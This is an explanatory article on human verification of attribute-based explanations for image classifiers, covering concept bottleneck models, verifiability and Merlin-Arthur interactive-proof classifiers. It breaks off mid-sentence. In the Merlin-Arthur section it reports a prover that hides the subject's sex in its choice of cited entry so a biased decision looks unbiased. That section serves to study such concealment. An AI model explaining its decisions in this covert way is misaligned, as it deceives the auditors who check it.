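# Human verification of attribute-based explanations for image classifiers

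## Attribute-based explanations and what can be checked by looking

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as one of 200 bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label from pixels using millions of fitted numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. An attribute-based explanation accounts for the label by citing properties with ordinary names, such as a striped chest or a red head. Anyone can check the picture for these properties, though how much that check establishes depends on what they want to know. If the explanation cites a striped chest and the chest is plain, the explanation is false, whatever happened inside the network.

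An *attribute* is a named property of an image that can be present, absent or present to a degree. The *attribute value* is the number a model gives an attribute in one image, often between 0 and 1. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, treat this number as the probability that the property is present, while the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) allows it to mean either existence or strength. If a bird has faint stripes in plain view, the value for stripes should be high if it measures probability and low if it measures strength. A *visual check* is a person's judgement, from looking at the image, of whether an attribute statement is true of it.

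### The concept bottleneck model

In an ordinary network, nobody can say in advance which part represents "striped chest", and there may be no such part. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) has one by design ("concept" is these papers' word for an attribute). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea from face and animal recognition and split the classifier in two. An encoder g maps the image x to a list of attribute values, c = g(x), and a predictor f computes the label from that list alone, y = f(c). Everything the model uses to choose a label therefore has to pass through the attribute values.

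Training such a model requires pictures with both kinds of label. Koh and colleagues used CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and kept 112 of its 312 attributes. Their three versions of the CBM were less accurate than an ordinary network on this dataset, mislabelling between 20 and 24 per cent of the test birds, compared with 17.5 per cent. On knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from attributes such as bone spurs, the CBMs did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better.

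In this example, with invented species and numbers, a CBM uses three attributes to sort photographs into marsh finches and hill finches. The function f is a weighted sum, and the label is "marsh finch" if the sum is above zero and "hill finch" otherwise.

| Attribute | Value from g | Weight in f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.80 |
| Red head | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.60 |
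| White throat | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| Sum | | | +1.27 |

The label is "marsh finch", and the explanation might read: marsh finch, because the chest is striped, the throat is white and the head is not red. A person who reads this could want to know three different things:

1. Is the attribute in the image?
2. Did the classifier use it?
3. Is the label right?

### Is the attribute in the image?

If the chest in the photograph is plain, a viewer can see that the value 0.9 is a mistake without knowing anything about finches. In a CBM, the viewer can also correct it. Changing 0.9 to 0 lowers the sum to −0.53 and changes the label to "hill finch". Koh and colleagues built much of their case for CBMs on such corrections, since people often find it easier to identify a wing colour than an exact species. They also note that a correction shows how the model responds when a value inside it changes,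 and is not evidence of what would happen if a real bird lost its stripes.

### Did the classifier use it?

The viewer can see the white throat in the photograph, so the statement is true. But the throat has little effect on the sum, which drops only from 1.27 to 1.20 when the throat's value is set to 0. The photograph doesn't show the throat's weight of 0.1. To find it, someone has to read f, or change the value and watch the output.

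A weighted sum can at least be inspected directly, but the encoder g is a neural network, which makes it harder to check. Suppose that marsh finches nearly always sat among reeds in the training photographs, and that g learned to return a high value for "striped chest" whenever reeds were in view. The bird in today's photograph does have stripes, so the statement passes the visual check, and f did use the value 0.9. But g produced that value from the reeds, so the stripes had no part in the label. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a problem for CBMs in general, because a value named "has stripes" may depend on the background or an unrelated texture, and a user of a standard CBM has no direct way to find out.

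There is good evidence that something like this happens. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) showed a CBM a generated picture of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. The model still reported a blue crown, and its full list of values was exactly the one that belongs to the Blue Jay as a species. They then generated 38,400 bird images, each with one attribute swapped, and found that the CBMs they tested could not reliably detect the swapped attribute. They conclude that these models infer attributes from the species. If so, the model recognises a Blue Jay first and then fills in the blue crown. A visual check would not reveal this on an ordinary photograph of a Blue Jay, because the crown there is blue.

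Single annotations in CUB were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A network that recognises species perfectly can therefore use the species as a shortcut and score perfectly on attributes without taking any account of the wing.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a second way for attribute values to drift from their names. When g and f learn together, g can improve the final prediction by packing extra information about the label into the attribute values. The team tested this on knee X-rays by allowing each model only one attribute. A predictor that received the radiologists' own grade for that attribute predicted the arthritis grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, with a root mean square error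 of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the attribute. The jointly trained CBM's error was only 0.44 to 0.50. Its learned value predicted the arthritis grade better than the radiologists' grade for the attribute did, so it must have carried other information. Most of that advantage disappeared when g learned from the attribute labels alone. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that fully separate training, which keeps the values closest to their human meaning, tends to give worse predictions.

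The attribute values still depend on more than the background. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of place in training and reshuffling the pairings for the test. The ordinary network mislabelled 63 per cent of the test birds, and the CBMs mislabelled 48 to 50 per cent. The bottleneck gave some protection against the background, but an error rate near one half does not justify trusting the attribute names without checking them.

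The direct way to learn which attributes a classifier uses is to change one, keep the rest fixed and record the output. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues could do this because they used computer-drawn animals and controlled every property (*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, 2022). Changing the leg position flipped the predicted class in 41.7 per cent of cases, while changing the colour flipped it in 7.1 per cent. It is rarely possible to change one attribute this cleanly in photographs of real birds.

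Colamonaco and colleagues try instead to make part of g visible. Their model stores a set of image parts and a list of attributes for each. "Red" is on only if some part of the new picture resembles a stored part labelled red. A person can check whether the stored parts labelled red are red, and delete or relabel the bad ones, which is an improvement over seeing only a number. The person still has to trust the network's measure of resemblance, which could match two parts by shape when the person sees a match in colour.

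### Is the label right?

The answer depends on what marsh finches look like, and neither the picture nor the list of attributes provides that information. A viewer who confirms the stripes but does not know which finch has them has learned nothing about whether the label is correct. In their bird experiment, Bogani and colleagues therefore told participants who saw the attributes that a striped chest and a white throat indicate the Savannah sparrow, and that a warm-coloured chest indicates Le Conte's sparrow. They also showed these participants three example photographs of each species. Whether such help improves people's decisions is a separate empirical question.

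Even a viewer who knows all this needs attributes that determine the label. The knee X-ray attributes nearly do. In the test by Margeloiu and colleagues, the radiologists' grades for all ten attributes together predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.16. For the sparrows, Bogani and colleagues report that their predictor labelled all 59 test photographs correctly when given the true attribute values. That result deserves little weight because CUB assigns attributes by species and the team picked six on which the two species differ, so the "true" values necessarily identify the species.

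### Other forms of explanation

Explanations can take forms other than a bare attribute statement. *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2020) adds a contrast with a *counter-class*, another class that the explanation compares with the predicted one. For example, the bird is a Cardinal because it has a crested head and a red beak; if it had a plain head and a black beak, it would be a Pine Grosbeak. A *counterfactual image*, an edited copy of the picture that changes the classifier's output, shows a similar contrast without words.

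A *heatmap* is an overlay that marks the image regions to which some method attributes the output. Sixt and colleagues point out that a heatmap cannot separate colour from shape, because they occupy the same pixels. In one of Gulshad and Smeulders's examples, the heatmap for a correctly labelled red-winged blackbird looks much like the one for a slightly altered copy that the network misclassified, although the attribute values for "orange wing" and "red head" had clearly changed. Heatmaps can also mislead about attributes themselves. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that the one for "leg color" missed the leg. They acknowledge that the heatmap methods may be ill-suited to concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which makes this weaker evidence than their single-attribute test.

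Other methods search a trained network for recurring patterns of activity. Researchers illustrate each of these unnamed features with the pictures that activate it most, and a person has to work out what the pictures have in common. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) lists this manual labelling as the main limitation of its own method, because it slows the reader down and does not scale to many features.

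| Form of explanation | Is the attribute in the image? | Did the classifier use it? | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute statement | Looking can answer. | Looking cannot answer. In a CBM, f shows the weight of the value but not what g responded to. | Looking helps if the viewer knows which class has the attribute. |
| Contrast with a counter-class | Looking can answer for the predicted class. The other half needs a picture of the counter-class. | Looking cannot answer. | The contrast supplies some of the missing knowledge, if it is accurate. |
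| Counterfactual image | The viewer has to spot and name the difference, which must be large enough to see. | Partly. The edit did change the output, but several attributes may have changed at once. | Looking helps only if the viewer knows the classes. |
| Heatmap | It names no attribute, only a region. | It suggests a region, as far as the method is sound. | It helps little. |
| Unnamed internal feature | Looking can answer only after someone has named the feature. | Measurement inside the network can answer. The chosen name may still be wrong. | Looking helps only with a good name and knowledge of the classes. |

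Gulshad and Smeulders note that some explanations justify a decision in terms people understand but lack a causal link to it, while others trace the cause inside the network but are hard for people to read. A counterfactual image comes closest to being both causal and easy to understand, because changing the image changes the classifier's output, and anyone can see the changed image.

### What blocks a visual check

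Even a careful viewer may be unable to tell whether an attribute is in the image if the body part is hidden. CUB assigns attributes by species, so a bird photographed from behind can still carry the label "striped breast", as Bogani and colleagues note. They kept only photographs that showed every relevant body part. Koh and colleagues used CUB's visibility labels for a similar purpose and corrected a value only where the part was in view. If a study accepts only yes or no, and not "cannot tell", viewers will have to guess about hidden parts.

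Attribute words can be vague, so one CUB annotator calls a belly red and another calls it rufous, a reddish brown. Bogani and colleagues dropped attributes that seemed open to interpretation, such as the main colour of the body. Two of them then judged the remaining attributes independently and agreed on 90 per cent of the bird judgements. Agreement was 74 per cent in a parallel experiment with emails, which used attributes such as "operational tone". Since two careful people differed on one bird judgement in ten, the model is not always wrong when a viewer disagrees with it.

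A viewer may also not know the term. Few people outside birdwatching could point to a nape, the back of the neck, so Bogani and colleagues renamed several attributes for lay participants. But renaming an attribute can change its meaning. They changed "brown crown" to "crested head", but the crown is the top of any bird's head and a crest is a raised tuft of feathers. Participants who looked for a tuft were checking a different property from the one in the labels used to train the encoder.

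Some properties, such as a bird's song, are not visual, and others are not visible in a single picture. Certain grades in the knee data, such as 1.2 or 1.4, record how the joint changed over time. Koh and colleagues dropped the fractions because nobody could read them from a single X-ray.

The last difficulty is that even when an attribute is in plain view, a viewer may not be able to tell how strongly the model detects it. Bogani and colleagues showed each attribute as a box, blue for detected and grey for not detected, and warned participants that the same boxes can lead to different labels because the model also weighs how strongly it detects each attribute. In the invented finch example, if values above 0.5 count as detected, the photograph above has a striped chest, a white throat and no red head. A second photograph with values of 0.6 for the chest, 0.45 for the head and 0.7 for the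 throat gives the same three boxes, but its sum is −0.08 and its label is "hill finch". A viewer could confirm every box in both photographs and still not know why the labels differ, unless the difference in the stripes or in the red of the head is large enough to see.

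## Theory: what makes an explanation checkable

Someone who has confirmed that a bird's chest is striped may still have to decide whether to accept the classifier's label. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with this decision only as far as it lets the person verify whether the label is correct. On their view, what the classifier actually used matters much less for a single decision. An inaccurate account of the classifier's workings can still point to evidence that shows whether the label is correct, just as people often reach an answer by intuition and then justify it with an argument that others can check.

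Their standard of success is that a person and a classifier together do better than either alone. In their invented example, a task has 1,000 possible labels, a person called Avery is right 80 per cent of the time, and the classifier is right only 10 per cent of the time. If the explanations let Avery recognise every correct label the classifier gives, she can accept those and work out the rest herself. She is then right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent of the time, so even a very poor classifier helps a little if its correct labels are easy to recognise.

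Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the model's answer, and the team of person and model did not beat both the person alone and the model alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team beat both. The team also beat both in the other three, but it did so even when people saw only the label and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. All three image-classification results are among those without verification. This pattern is weaker evidence than an experimental test because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were published, and because the five successes come from question answering and mazes, which differ from the other tasks in many ways.

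They also claim that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. No one can tell for certain from a defendant's file whether that person will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on chance and on facts nobody recorded. Identifying a bird in a photograph is different because the bird already belongs to some species, so the difficulty lies in the viewer's knowledge or the quality of the evidence.

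*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation is useful only if it is verifiable. It objects that they overlook how explanations, predictions and features of the case can be correlated. For example, a viewer who has noticed that a classifier is usually wrong when it cites a white throat has a reason to distrust the next label explained that way, even if she has no idea which species she is looking at. This is a good objection to the word "only", but a viewer must know the classifier's record to use such a correlation, and someone seeing an explanation for the first time doesn't know it.

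### One symbol or many weak cues

If a classifier labels a road sign "bicycle lane" and cites the bicycle symbol on it, anyone who knows the sign can verify the label at a glance. Fok and Weld use a maze as their example of an easy check. The question is whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit, and the explanation is a line drawn through the maze. Finding a route may take a long search, but following the line to see whether it crosses a wall is quick.

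Even in the maze example, finding an error in the explanation doesn't show that the answer is wrong. If the line crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another route. Similarly, an image's label may be right even if the stripes cited in the explanation are missing.

Labels that depend on many weak cues are much harder to verify. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a program labels a film review "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise is a sensible reason to call a review positive, but the reviewer also complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who checks only the highlighted words cannot find the mistake, because it lies in how the program weighed them against the rest of the review.

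Confirming the attributes an explanation cites doesn't always verify the label. Suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has at least 11 of 20 listed attributes, and an explanation cites five. Even if a viewer confirms all five, the label is right only if the bird also has at least six of the other 15.

Listing all 20 attributes would fill the gap, but a few disagreements could then lead a viewer to reject the label. Bogani and colleagues' two checkers disagreed on about one bird judgement in ten, which would be two in a list of 20. If the classifier counts 12 attributes as present, the label still holds when the viewer disagrees about one of them, but when she disagrees about two, she counts ten and rejects it. She would also have done the whole classification herself, so the explanation would have saved her little work.

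Fok and Weld describe two ways in which checking the reasons can mislead someone about the label. The classifier may give a credible reason for a wrong label, as with the film review. The label may also be right when the stated reason is wrong, and the viewer may then reject a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to identify the bird from scratch. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation sometimes exposes an obvious fault, for example when a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, but they think such cases are too rare to help much with most decisions.

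### Necessary and sufficient attributes

The bicycle symbol and the 20 weak cues differ in their logical relation to the label. An attribute is *necessary* for a label if everything with that label has it, so its absence refutes the label. An attribute is *sufficient* if only things with that label have it, so its presence establishes the label. The presence of a merely necessary attribute does not establish the label, nor does the absence of a merely sufficient one refute it. For example, speed limit signs for 80 and 30 both contain a 0, so finding a 0 does not tell them apart.

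*Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020) describes a program that checks a network's label against the attributes reported with it. The networks classified German traffic signs into 43 classes and reported attributes such as colours, shapes, digits and symbols. For each class, the researchers specified conditions that the attributes had to meet. The program listed every class whose conditions the reported attributes met, and accepted the network's label only if it was the only class on the list.

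| Network's label | Some of the reported attributes | Classes that fit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 | Round, red and white, 8, 0 | Speed limit 80 | Accept |
| Speed limit 80 | Round, red and white, 0 | None | Reject |
| Bicycle lane | Bicycle symbol, uneven-road symbol | Bicycle lane, bumpy road | Reject |

The second row is missing the necessary 8. In the third row, the network outputs sufficient attributes for two different classes, so at least one of these outputs must be wrong.

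Their best network labelled 98.0 per cent of signs correctly. Among the labels that passed the check, 99.4 per cent were correct, but the check rejected 11.7 per cent of all signs, so about ten of every twelve rejected labels were right. Rejecting that many correct labels may be acceptable if a person can look at the rejected signs, but much less so in a moving car.

The check relied on attributes that the network itself reported, and its benefit depended on how the network predicted them. In one version, the network predicted the attributes separately from the class, and the check raised accuracy from 92.3 to 98.1 per cent while rejecting 15 per cent of signs. Another version used the class to predict the attributes. Its attribute reports were more accurate, but the check raised accuracy only from 92.0 to 95.3 per cent, rejecting 10 per cent. The different rejection rates explain part of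 the gap. But attributes inferred from a wrong class also tend to agree with that class, leaving no contradiction to detect. Bader and colleagues' Blue Jay example shows the same weakness, as the model reported the bird's yellow crown as blue. A person who looks at the sign or bird directly supplies evidence that does not depend on the network's label.

Traffic authorities design signs so that a few attributes determine the class, which is rarely true of birds. Still, a weighted sum can contain necessary and sufficient attributes too. In the finch classifier described earlier, the striped chest (weight +2.0) and the white throat (+0.1) can add at most 2.1 to the sum. Once the value for a red head (−3.0) reaches 0.7, it subtracts at least 2.1, so the sum cannot rise above zero and the label is "hill finch" whatever the other values are. A clearly red head is therefore sufficient for "hill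 finch". Stripes are neither necessary nor sufficient for "marsh finch", although they contributed most to the label in the original example.

However, this calculation only shows which label the classifier will output. To verify that the label is correct, a person also needs to know whether hill finches really are the only finches with red heads. For traffic signs, the official designs show whether a feature is unique to one sign.

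### Adding an adversary

In the checks described so far, the explanation presents evidence for the classifier's own label. Every statement in it can be true and the explanation can still be worthless, if equally true statements would support a different label. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding a second explainer that tries to get wrong labels accepted. The design comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier tests claims from a prover it cannot trust.

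Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both classes contain sea and sky equally often. Three programs take part:

1. Merlin, the cooperative prover, sees the whole picture and selects a small part of it to lead Arthur to the correct label.
2. Morgana, the adversarial prover, selects a part of the same picture to lead Arthur to the wrong label.
3. Arthur, the verifier, receives one of these parts without any sign of who selected it. He answers "boat", "island" or "don't know".

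*Completeness* is the share of pictures for which Arthur gives the correct label when Merlin selects the part. *Soundness* is the share for which Arthur avoids the wrong label when Morgana selects it. Both are needed because "don't know" counts against completeness but not against soundness, so an Arthur who always gave that answer would have perfect soundness and zero completeness.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree on a code. Merlin sends a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur classifies every picture correctly. A person checking these explanations would find sea where Merlin pointed in every boat picture. But island pictures contain just as much sea, so the sea is not evidence of a boat. Merlin recognised the boat in some other way and used the sea to pass on the answer.

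Morgana breaks the code by sending Arthur the sky from a boat picture, and he answers "island". Arthur can stop this only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send something that only the correct class contains, such as part of the boat. The adversary tests whether the same kind of evidence is available for the wrong label. A check in which the explainer always cooperates does not test this, and neither does a person who only looks for the cited attribute in the picture.

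*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) gives the more familiar example of an Arthur who accepts water as evidence of a ship. He will be right about most ships, since most ships are on water, but an adversary can fool him with any picture of water that has no ship in it. Wäldchen suggests that an auditor could act as this adversary against a company's classifier.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the scheme on census records instead of pictures, using a classifier deliberately trained to accept only men. Merlin could send one entry from each record and was penalised for revealing the person's sex. With no soundness requirement, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the choice of entry revealed the sex while the explanation appeared unbiased. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin went back to sending the sex openly, despite the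 penalty. Under a much larger penalty, Merlin hid the sex, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent and the classifier stopped discriminating.

### What the two scores guarantee

The scheme also comes with a theorem about *precision*. The precision of a piece of evidence is the probability that another picture containing it has the same label. For the sea in the boat example it is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Let m be the share of pictures that Arthur fails to label correctly with Merlin's help, and d the share on which Morgana deceives him, each taken for the worse of the two classes. If the classes are equally large, Merlin's average precision is at least

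1 − m − kd / (1 − m + kd).

The factor k grows if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding persuasive evidence. It also grows with a property of the data that Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. With m = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the guaranteed precision is 0.93 if k is 1 and 0.78 if k is 10. If k is 50, it is 0.44, which is too low to be useful.

An artificial set of 14 pictures from the same paper shows how the check can fail because of the data. Class A has six pictures with one fruit each, all different, and one picture with six fish. Class B has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with all six fruits. Each fruit appears once in each class, so on its own it is not evidence for either. Yet the code "fruit means A, fish means B" works on 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can exploit only the two pictures with six objects, and their share of the set would shrink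 towards zero with more kinds of fruit and fish.

Nobody can currently confirm that a realistic set of photographs is free of such patterns. Wäldchen proved that finding the most deceptive code of this kind is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. He cautions that deception is still possible in practice.

The adversary also cannot expose a correlation that holds throughout the data. If every photograph of a marsh finch has reeds in it and no other photograph does, Morgana cannot send reeds as misleading evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that high-precision evidence can still rest on a spurious correlation.

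### The Neural Concept Verifier

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their theorem on small images of handwritten digits, where the evidence was a set of pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixels with attributes. A separate network, fixed during training, first turns the image into a list of attribute values. Merlin and Morgana each select 12 of these values for computer-drawn scenes and 32 for photographs. Arthur receives only the selected values and either names a class or declines to answer.

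On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using attributes instead of pixels raised completeness from 15 to 83 per cent, with soundness above 99.9 per cent. An ordinary network labelled 81 per cent of the images correctly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attribute version reached 67 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for an ordinary network.

Arthur is a neural network, not a person, and it never sees the image. If the first network reports "striped chest" because it has detected reeds, Arthur treats that value like any other. High soundness means that selected attribute values seldom lead Arthur to a wrong answer. It is not evidence that the attributes are in the image, or that a person would not be misled by the same selection. A person could check the attributes by looking at the image, although 32 is a long list for one photograph. Turan and colleagues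 warn that noisy or entangled attributes reduce accuracy and human understanding.

They also treat the precision theorem as motivation for their method and do not measure the guarantee in their experiments. The quantities behind k cannot in general be determined from the data. Precision is hard to estimate for the attribute values they used on photographs, because two pictures seldom have the same combination of values.

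One of their experiments shows how much the adversary depends on counterexamples. In a set of computer-drawn scenes, an irrelevant property such as the colour grey went with a particular class during training but not in the test. When all the training pictures followed this pattern, the verifier's accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on the test than on pictures with the pattern. The drop was 3.7 points for a concept bottleneck model with a similarly flexible predictor, so the adversary gave no protection. When 1 per cent of the training pictures broke the pattern, the verifier had the smaller drop, 2.3 points compared with 4.3 for the other model.

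### Same label, different reasons

Suppose every marsh finch in a collection of photographs has a striped chest and a white throat, and no hill finch has either. One classifier could rely on the stripes and another on the throat, and both would label every photograph correctly. The explanation "marsh finch, because the chest is striped" is true of the pictures and plausible for both classifiers. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what the classifier used, so this one is faithful only for the first classifier.

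This is a case of what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many different models can explain a dataset almost equally well (*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. So it would be a mistake to read the explanation as an account of what distinguishes the two finches.

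In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) adapted six existing image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, and produced a heatmap for each prediction. Two of the networks predicted the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63. But heatmaps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, and with one method the average agreement was close to zero for nearly every pair of networks.

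Retraining the same network, by contrast, usually produced similar heatmaps, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for one method. This stability is less reassuring because the researchers kept the main part of each network fixed and retrained only a small predictor on top, which made large changes unlikely. An explanation that stays similar after retraining may simply reflect the choice of network.

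The study also found that two of the six networks relied on picture quality to predict authenticity ratings, since people tend to rate high-quality pictures as more authentic. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings that picture quality could account for, these two networks' predictions had almost no relation to authenticity. Anyone using these networks' heatmaps to study what makes a picture look authentic would therefore have been studying picture quality.

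This evidence is indirect for attribute-based explanations, because the explanations were heatmaps for predicted ratings, not attribute statements about class labels. Some of the disagreement may also come from the heatmap methods. For instance, the method with near-zero agreement assigns a value to each pixel and smooths the result very little.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes to limit the possible explanations by fixing the list of attributes before training and making every model compute its output through them. A concept bottleneck model does much the same for images. Two explanations then use the same vocabulary, but this would not distinguish the two finch classifiers, because the striped chest and the white throat would both be on the list. To tell the classifiers apart, someone would have to inspect their weights or find a bird with a striped chest and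 no white throat to test them on.

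## Comparing the explanation's attributes with the image

A researcher can alter an existing picture and see what changes, instead of searching for a finch with a striped chest and no white throat. Gulshad and Smeulders alter a photograph slightly until an ordinary network changes its label, and they record which attribute values change too. They use these values to state which attributes are present in the photograph and which are absent. A viewer can then check both claims against the photograph.

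### From attribute values to a statement

The method involves two classifiers. An ordinary network labels the photograph directly, and its labels are the ones that need explaining. An attribute-based classifier takes the features that the ordinary network computes and converts them into attribute values. Producing an explanation takes five steps:

1. Predict the attribute values of the photograph x. If θ(x) is the list of features, the attribute values are A = θ(x)W, where W is a table of fitted numbers. Every class y also has a list of annotated values, φ(y), and the attribute-based classifier picks the class whose list is nearest to A.
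2. Perturb the photograph. Each round adds α · sign(∇L) to the pixels. L is a measure of how badly the ordinary network does on the correct label, the sign of ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel makes L larger, and α is the size of the step. No pixel may end up more than ε away from its original value. If the network's label changes, the new label is the counter-class.
3. Predict the attribute values of the perturbed copy, Â, in the same way.
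4. Select the attributes to cite. For the original photograph, this is the attribute i with the largest value of Aᵢ − φᵢ(counter-class). For the copy, it is the attribute with the largest value of Âᵢ − φᵢ(original class).
5. Add a counter-example: the photograph of the counter-class whose predicted attribute values are closest to Â.

The perturbation moves the image away from its own label but not toward any specific other class. Gulshad and Smeulders describe the result as the closest counter-class, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A viewer who wants to know why the bird is not a hill finch gets an answer only if the perturbed image happens to be classified as one.

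Suppose the network labels a photograph "marsh finch" and its perturbed copy "hill finch", with these invented values:

| Attribute | Original photograph | Perturbed copy | Change | List for marsh finch | List for hill finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Red head | 0.15 | 0.65 | +0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| White throat | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

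In the original image, the striped chest is the attribute whose value most exceeds the one listed for the hill finch (0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75). In the copy, the red head is the attribute whose value most exceeds the one listed for the marsh finch (0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55). The explanation is therefore "This is a marsh finch because the chest is striped; if the head were red, it would be a hill finch." The explanation leaves out the white throat, whose value barely changed.

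The selection rule can also pick attributes that barely changed. Gulshad and Smeulders write that they select the attributes that change most, but their formulas compare each predicted value with the other class's annotated value. Suppose that "long tail" has an annotated value of 0.10 for both finch classes, but the model wrongly predicts 0.95 for the original and 0.94 for the copy. If the resulting gaps of 0.85 and 0.84 are the largest, the rule selects the long tail both times, although its predicted value changed by only 0.01. Subtracting A from Â would avoid this.

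### What a viewer can confirm

A viewer can confirm that the finch in the photograph has a striped chest and no red head. She can also check the counter-example to see whether at least one hill finch has a red head. The perturbed copy is less helpful because the perturbation makes small changes to individual pixels and is not meant to alter the bird. The copy still shows a striped chest, even though the value for stripes has fallen from 0.85 to 0.30. So a large attribute difference inside a model need not match any difference a person could see, and perception experiments are needed to establish what people see.

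In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) automated the visual check on perturbed images, using a separate object detector to find the cited attributes in each picture. In one perturbed bird photograph, the detector found the brown wing, the long wing and the long tail, which the right and wrong species share, but not the multicoloured breast, which belongs to the wrong species. Gulshad and colleagues attribute this to a lack of visual evidence in the picture, as one would expect if the bird looks the same as before.

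However, the detector is a network that can make errors, and it was trained on a different set of pictures with 400 attribute annotations. It may miss an attribute that is clearly visible. Its boxes also show where the detector found an attribute, which may not be the part of the image the classifier used for that attribute's value.

The attribute values may also fail to explain the ordinary network's label, because the perturbation targets that network and not the attribute-based classifier. On CUB, with ε = 0.01, the perturbation lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 81 to 31 per cent and the attribute-based classifier's from 77 to about 57 per cent. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, the ordinary network gave a wrong label while the attribute values still indicated the right species, and they therefore cannot explain the network's mistake.

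Gulshad and Smeulders conclude that attributes provide explanations that people can understand. Neither their paper nor the 2019 version tests this with people. The evidence consists of accuracy figures, distances between attribute values, and the papers' own examples.

### Similar species and different animals

A dataset is *fine-grained* if its classes are closely related, like the bird species in CUB, and *coarse-grained* if they differ widely. Gulshad and Smeulders compared CUB with two coarse-grained datasets, including Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. For each photograph that changed class, they measured how far the perturbation moved the attribute values and compared this with the distance between the two classes' annotated attribute lists.

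On AwA2 the values moved less than the distance between the classes, and on CUB they moved a distance similar to that between the classes. Gulshad and Smeulders infer that changing one attribute may be enough to turn one animal into another in a coarse-grained dataset, whereas a fine-grained dataset requires changes to many. They reason that related species share many attributes.

This inference doesn't follow from the distances. Related species have similar lists, so a modest movement can cover the whole gap between them. A movement of 0.6 covers all of a gap of 0.6 but only 60 per cent of a gap of 1. A few large changes can also produce the same distance as many small ones, because the measure is the square root of the summed squared changes. For example, one attribute that changes by 0.6 produces the same distance as nine attributes that change by 0.2 each.

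A viewer might easily notice one large difference and miss nine small ones. In an AwA2 example from the 2019 paper, the wrong class has claws, which a person can look for. One of the CUB examples in the 2020 paper is much harder to check. The bird has green eyes and a needle-shaped bill, and it would be a Cape Glossy Starling if it had olive eyes and a dagger-shaped bill. The viewer has to tell green from olive in an eye that fills a tiny part of the photograph. The explanation also includes "undertail color none", and it is unclear what a viewer should look for to confirm that.

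### Explaining a label by what is missing

A perturbation that leaves the bird looking the same gives the viewer nothing new to inspect. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead generate a realistic new picture with an added attribute. They mainly explain a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into eight classes, such as "young, male, smiling". Each explanation has two parts. The *pertinent negative* is a small set of attributes missing from the picture that would change the label if added. In one example, adding brown hair, makeup and a fringe changes the classifier's label from young, smiling man to old, smiling woman. The *pertinent positive* is a small set of image patches that would be enough on their own for the classifier to give the same label.

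To define "adding" an attribute, Luss and colleagues use a function gᵢ for each attribute i. The function is *monotonic*, meaning that a higher value always stands for more of the attribute. The method starts from the original picture x₀ and searches for a new picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

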